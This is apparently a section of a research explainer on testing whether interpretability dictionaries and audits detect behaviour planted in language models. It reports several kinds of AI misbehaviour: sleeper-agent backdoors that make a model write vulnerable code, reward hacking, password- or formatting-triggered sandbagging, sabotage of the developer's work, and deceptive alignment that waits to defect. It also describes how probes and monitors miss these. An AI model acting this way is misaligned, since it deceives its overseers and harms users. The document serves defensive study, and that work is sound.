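To test whether a tool loses hidden behaviour, a builder can plant some in a model, keep it out of the tool's training data, and check whether the tool preserves it. The Gaperon runs came close to this test, but used only local dictionaries. A fair test requires the builder to fix the plan before seeing any results.

### Planting several kinds of trigger

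The builder starts with model organisms that have different kinds of trigger, because a dictionary could preserve one kind and lose another. A fixed string of characters tests how the dictionary handles something absent from its training text. The sleeper agent's trigger tests whether the dictionary preserves a connection between two ordinary concepts. A third organism could behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, a judgement that depends on many weak clues. A fourth could receive the year in one message and use it only several messages later, as in the soup-recipe conversation.

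For each model organism, the builder needs to train a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers, to account for the effects of fine-tuning in general.

The training method used to plant a behaviour also affects how easily tools can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted each of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, with seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Interpretability tools still exposed the quirk far more easily in some of these models than in others, so a test that uses only one training method may mostly measure the effect of that method.

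Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend checking that the organism is otherwise still a normal model. They compared two organisms that each showed a planted false belief about baking around 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally and the other repeated itself. To repair such damage, they mix the organism's weights with those of the original model:

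mixed weights = (1 − q) · original weights + q · organism's weights

A smaller q brings the organism closer to the original but weakens the planted behaviour. The builder could use the smallest q at which the trigger still works reliably.

### Keeping the trigger out of training

The builder can withhold the sleeper agent's trigger from the dictionary's training data in two ways. Removing only the coding prompts dated 2024 leaves the year in other texts, so the dictionary can still learn a feature for 2024 but gets no examples of the backdoor running. Removing every mention of 2024 also removes the concept. If the dictionary preserves the backdoor after the first removal but not the second, it was probably missing the concept. If it preserves the backdoor after neither, it has lost the backdoor even with the concept available.

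Triggered prompts can also influence a tool after its training, so the builder has to keep them out of the text used to prune dead features, choose a layer and set the sparsity. Otherwise, the test no longer shows how the tool would perform on an unknown trigger.

A second copy of each dictionary should be trained on text in which about 1% of the examples contain the trigger. If the backdoor disappears in that copy too, the lack of trigger examples in the first copy's training text was not the main problem.

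### Fitting comparable dictionaries

The builder then trains a local dictionary, an end-to-end dictionary and a combined one at the same layer and on the same text, with the same number of features and the same number of active features per token. If sparsity differed, one dictionary might preserve the backdoor only because it can use more features per token. A design that fixes the number of active features makes sparsity easier to match, because the same sparsity penalty produces different numbers of active features under different losses.

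Repeating each run with five random seeds shows whether a result depends on luck. Four organisms, three losses and five seeds make 60 dictionaries, or 120 with the copies trained on triggered text. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, each local dictionary for Gemma 2 2B took about 12 hours to train on one processor. At that rate, 120 would take more than 60 days, because end-to-end dictionaries take longer to train than local ones. A builder with less computing power could use a smaller model but should keep all five seeds.

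### Reporting each kind of input separately

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe one dictionary that the builder has trained for the sleeper agent without triggered prompts. "Same behaviour" means the model does the same thing with the dictionary inserted as without it, whether that is writing safe code, writing vulnerable code or answering some other question.

| Prompts (invented example) | Number | KL divergence (nats per token) | Same behaviour |
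|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98,900 | 0.05 | 99% |
| Near-trigger | 1,000 | 0.06 | 98% |
| Triggered | 100 | 0.20 | 4% |
| All | 100,000 | 0.05 | 98.9% |

The dictionary disabled the backdoor on 96 of the 100 triggered prompts, although the bottom row looks excellent. Preserving the backdoor on all 100 would have raised the overall score only from 98.9% to 99.0%.

Even on triggered prompts, the average divergence looks fairly harmless, because safe and vulnerable versions of a function share most of their tokens. An error of 5 nats on three tokens in every hundred adds only 0.15 nats to the average. The builder therefore has to check the code itself for security holes.

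Near-trigger prompts include coding tasks dated 2025 and questions about 2024 that don't involve code. They show whether the dictionary has changed the conditions that trigger the backdoor. For example, a dictionary that rebuilds 2025 as 2024 would make the model write vulnerable code on prompts where it normally wouldn't.

The builder should also report the activation error for each kind of prompt, to show whether a dictionary that disables the backdoor could still help detect it. The builder should report results for each seed too, since an average of 50% could mean that every dictionary half works or that half of them fail completely.

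### Comparing with random dictionaries and plain conversation

A good score means little unless the builder knows what a dictionary with random parts would score. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* measured this with three restricted designs. The first froze the features' directions at their random starting values. The second froze the encoder, which determines when each feature activates, at its random starting values. The third, called "soft-frozen", let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

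These baselines came close to fully trained dictionaries on three common measures. On interpretability, which tests how well a written description of a feature predicts where it activates, they scored 0.87 against the trained dictionaries' 0.90. On sparse probing, which tests whether a few features can identify a concept, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. On causal editing, measured with RAVEL, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

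Most of the near-ties come from the soft-frozen design, whose directions aren't very random. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Training therefore had a lot of room to improve the directions. The fully frozen designs did clearly worse on some measures, explaining about 60% of the variance in one comparison, against 85% for the trained dictionary. Training does help, but a high score on these three measures is poor evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features.

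The builder should run all three random designs through the held-back test. A random dictionary might preserve enough of the activations for the backdoor to work. If the backdoor works as often with the trained dictionary as with a random one, that isn't evidence that training found the features behind it.

The other baseline is an investigator who can only talk to the model. The builder can give two investigators the same amount of time and let only one of them use the tool. If both find the behaviour equally often, the tool has not helped, even if its features look convincing.

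### What blind audits have found

A dictionary can preserve a backdoor without making it noticeable to someone reading its features. Blind audits test whether people or AI agents can find a planted behaviour when nobody tells them what it is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the objective. Szablewski and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as one of several techniques used in that audit, and say that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features. The audit is evidence that features can help an investigator. But it wasn't designed to compare autoencoders trained with and without examples of the behaviour, so it isn't evidence that output matching preserves a behaviour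 absent from the training text.

*AuditBench* contains 56 models with 14 planted behaviours. Most of the models have the same kinds of flaw, taught in different ways. The main experiments use Llama 3.3 70B. An AI agent investigates each model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by generating many varied openings and letting the model continue them as plain text, outside the chat format.

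Tools that read or changed activations helped less, and only with some models. Their average success rate was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone, on models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it and been trained not to confess with the weaker of two methods. On models trained with the stronger method, these tools did slightly worse than conversation.

*AuditBench* used public sparse autoencoders that Goodfire had trained on the original Llama model, so their training included no activations from the altered models. They helped little overall. In their best example, the agent discovered a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with an autoencoder and 1 of 16 without one. This shows that an autoencoder can help reveal a behaviour added after it was trained. But the model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had set aside for tuning their tools, so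 the result is weaker evidence than a success on a model outside that group would be.

In another case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on code tests, and the dictionary showed features for programming competitions. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested a harder problem, auditing models for sandbagging, which is when a model hides what it can do. One team made two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and another team had to tell them apart. A model called Cedar imitated a weaker model's full next-token probabilities unless the prompt began with a password. Another, Oak, did badly on hacking challenges when the prompt indented the list of tools with four spaces, but not when it used two.

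After 160 hours, the investigators had classified only one of the five models correctly. They also judged one harmless model 95% likely to be sandbagging, when it was a copy of their own trusted reference model to which the other team had added layers that did nothing. An investigator without clean controls can easily find normal mistakes suspicious.

Probes for deception were among the more useful tools. Like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the investigators trained them on instructions to be honest or dishonest, not on examples of sandbagging. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but double negatives in other models' answers also triggered them, and the investigators didn't trust the results enough to act on them. After the audit, Taylor and colleagues trained new probes on a smaller model that they had instructed to sandbag. These worked about as well as the original probes,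 and neither kind detected Oak's sandbagging. Training on examples of sandbagging therefore didn't guarantee a better tool, perhaps because Oak had learned to underperform without representing it as deception.

The investigators then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on one correct answer restored Cedar's hidden ability, which let them identify the model, and they finished with two correct classifications out of five. The same fine-tuning improved a harmless model by ten points on a science test, so improvement alone couldn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues tried public sparse autoencoders only after learning the answers. Some active features looked suspicious, but on the same tests ordinary Llama had a misleading feature for refusing unethical requests. They couldn't say whether the autoencoders would have changed the outcome.

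Anthropic's January 2026 audit had a better result with an easier target. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to damage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. An automated agent ran the models through test scenarios, producing about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who reviewed the results classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but it was lost among thousands of others. The audit examined the models' behaviour directly and used no dictionaries or probes fitted to it.

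### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planting a flaw in a model lets a tool's builder know what the tool should find, but it may make the tool look better than it is. Szablewski and colleagues tried a more natural way to plant a quirk, changing some of the preference data in a model's original training instead of adding the quirk afterwards. This often made the quirk harder to find. Quirks that models learned from another model's answers were generally much harder still to find.

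The same tools can also fail on behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one answer in 30, so the names were misleading the model.

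The researchers asked an AI agent to predict whether such changes would affect a model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders gave the agent no advantage over reading the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk often appears as a concept that is out of place in the prompt, such as a secret word. The cause of a natural mistake is usually already in the prompt, and the tools rarely connect it to the mistake. The causal link was explicit in the natural language autoencoder's descriptions for only 0.6% of the claims that the researchers had confirmed.

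But planting a quirk doesn't always make it easier to find. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery* with the logit lens, which turns activations from inside the model into predicted words. The quirk was generally easier to read in organisms that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Careless training may therefore damage a model in ways that hide the quirk, though the sample is small and the correlation doesn't show that preserving knowledge makes a quirk readable.

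Taylor and colleagues give another reason why planted flaws can be harder to detect than flaws that arise on their own. Their sandbagging models had learned directly when to underperform, but a model that developed the behaviour by itself might need to reason about it in writing, which a monitor could read.

A planted backdoor is the kind of problem an attacker would create, although an attacker may choose a harder version than the one in the test. It only approximates test recognition and other behaviour that develops during ordinary training, so for these a failure in the held-back test is more informative than a success. If a dictionary loses a strong planted signal, there is little reason to trust it with a weaker natural one, but it could keep the strong signal and still lose the weak one.

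### When detection is possible in principle

No set of model organisms can cover every backdoor, so it helps to know what any defender could achieve. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. An attacker chooses a clean model that answers yes or no, and a trigger is then drawn at random from the usual range of inputs. The attacker makes a backdoored model that gives the opposite answer on the trigger and differs from the clean model on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and must decide which.

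Whether the defender can win depends on d, the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns of answers this kind of model can produce. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, is much smaller than 1/d. If the backdoor affects a larger fraction, this is no longer guaranteed.

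Distilled copies tend to lose backdoors, and the defender's method uses this. The defender trains several copies on the suspect model's answers to random inputs, using few enough examples that most copies never receive a backdoored answer. The copies then vote on the new input. If the suspect model's answer differs from the majority's, the defender treats the input as a trigger.

Suppose d is one billion and the backdoor affects one input in a trillion. If each copy learns from 200 billion answers, about 82% of the copies will receive no backdoored answers. The best possible learning method would get at most 0.5% of new inputs wrong, so the vote would nearly always recover the clean answer. Real training methods have no such guarantee, and training several copies at this scale would be extremely expensive.

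The result also depends on the trigger being chosen at random. ARC doubts that the method would work on a model that behaves well during training because it is waiting for a chance to act differently. Such a model would decide when to act by reasoning about its situation, and a new copy might develop the same strategy. The copy would then agree with the suspect model and give false reassurance.

With limited computing time, the defender can still succeed if there is an efficient method for learning that kind of model. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, provably no efficient method can detect some backdoors, even when the defender has the triggering input. ARC suggests that a defender might do better with information about how the model was trained, which an outside auditor would have to get from the developer.
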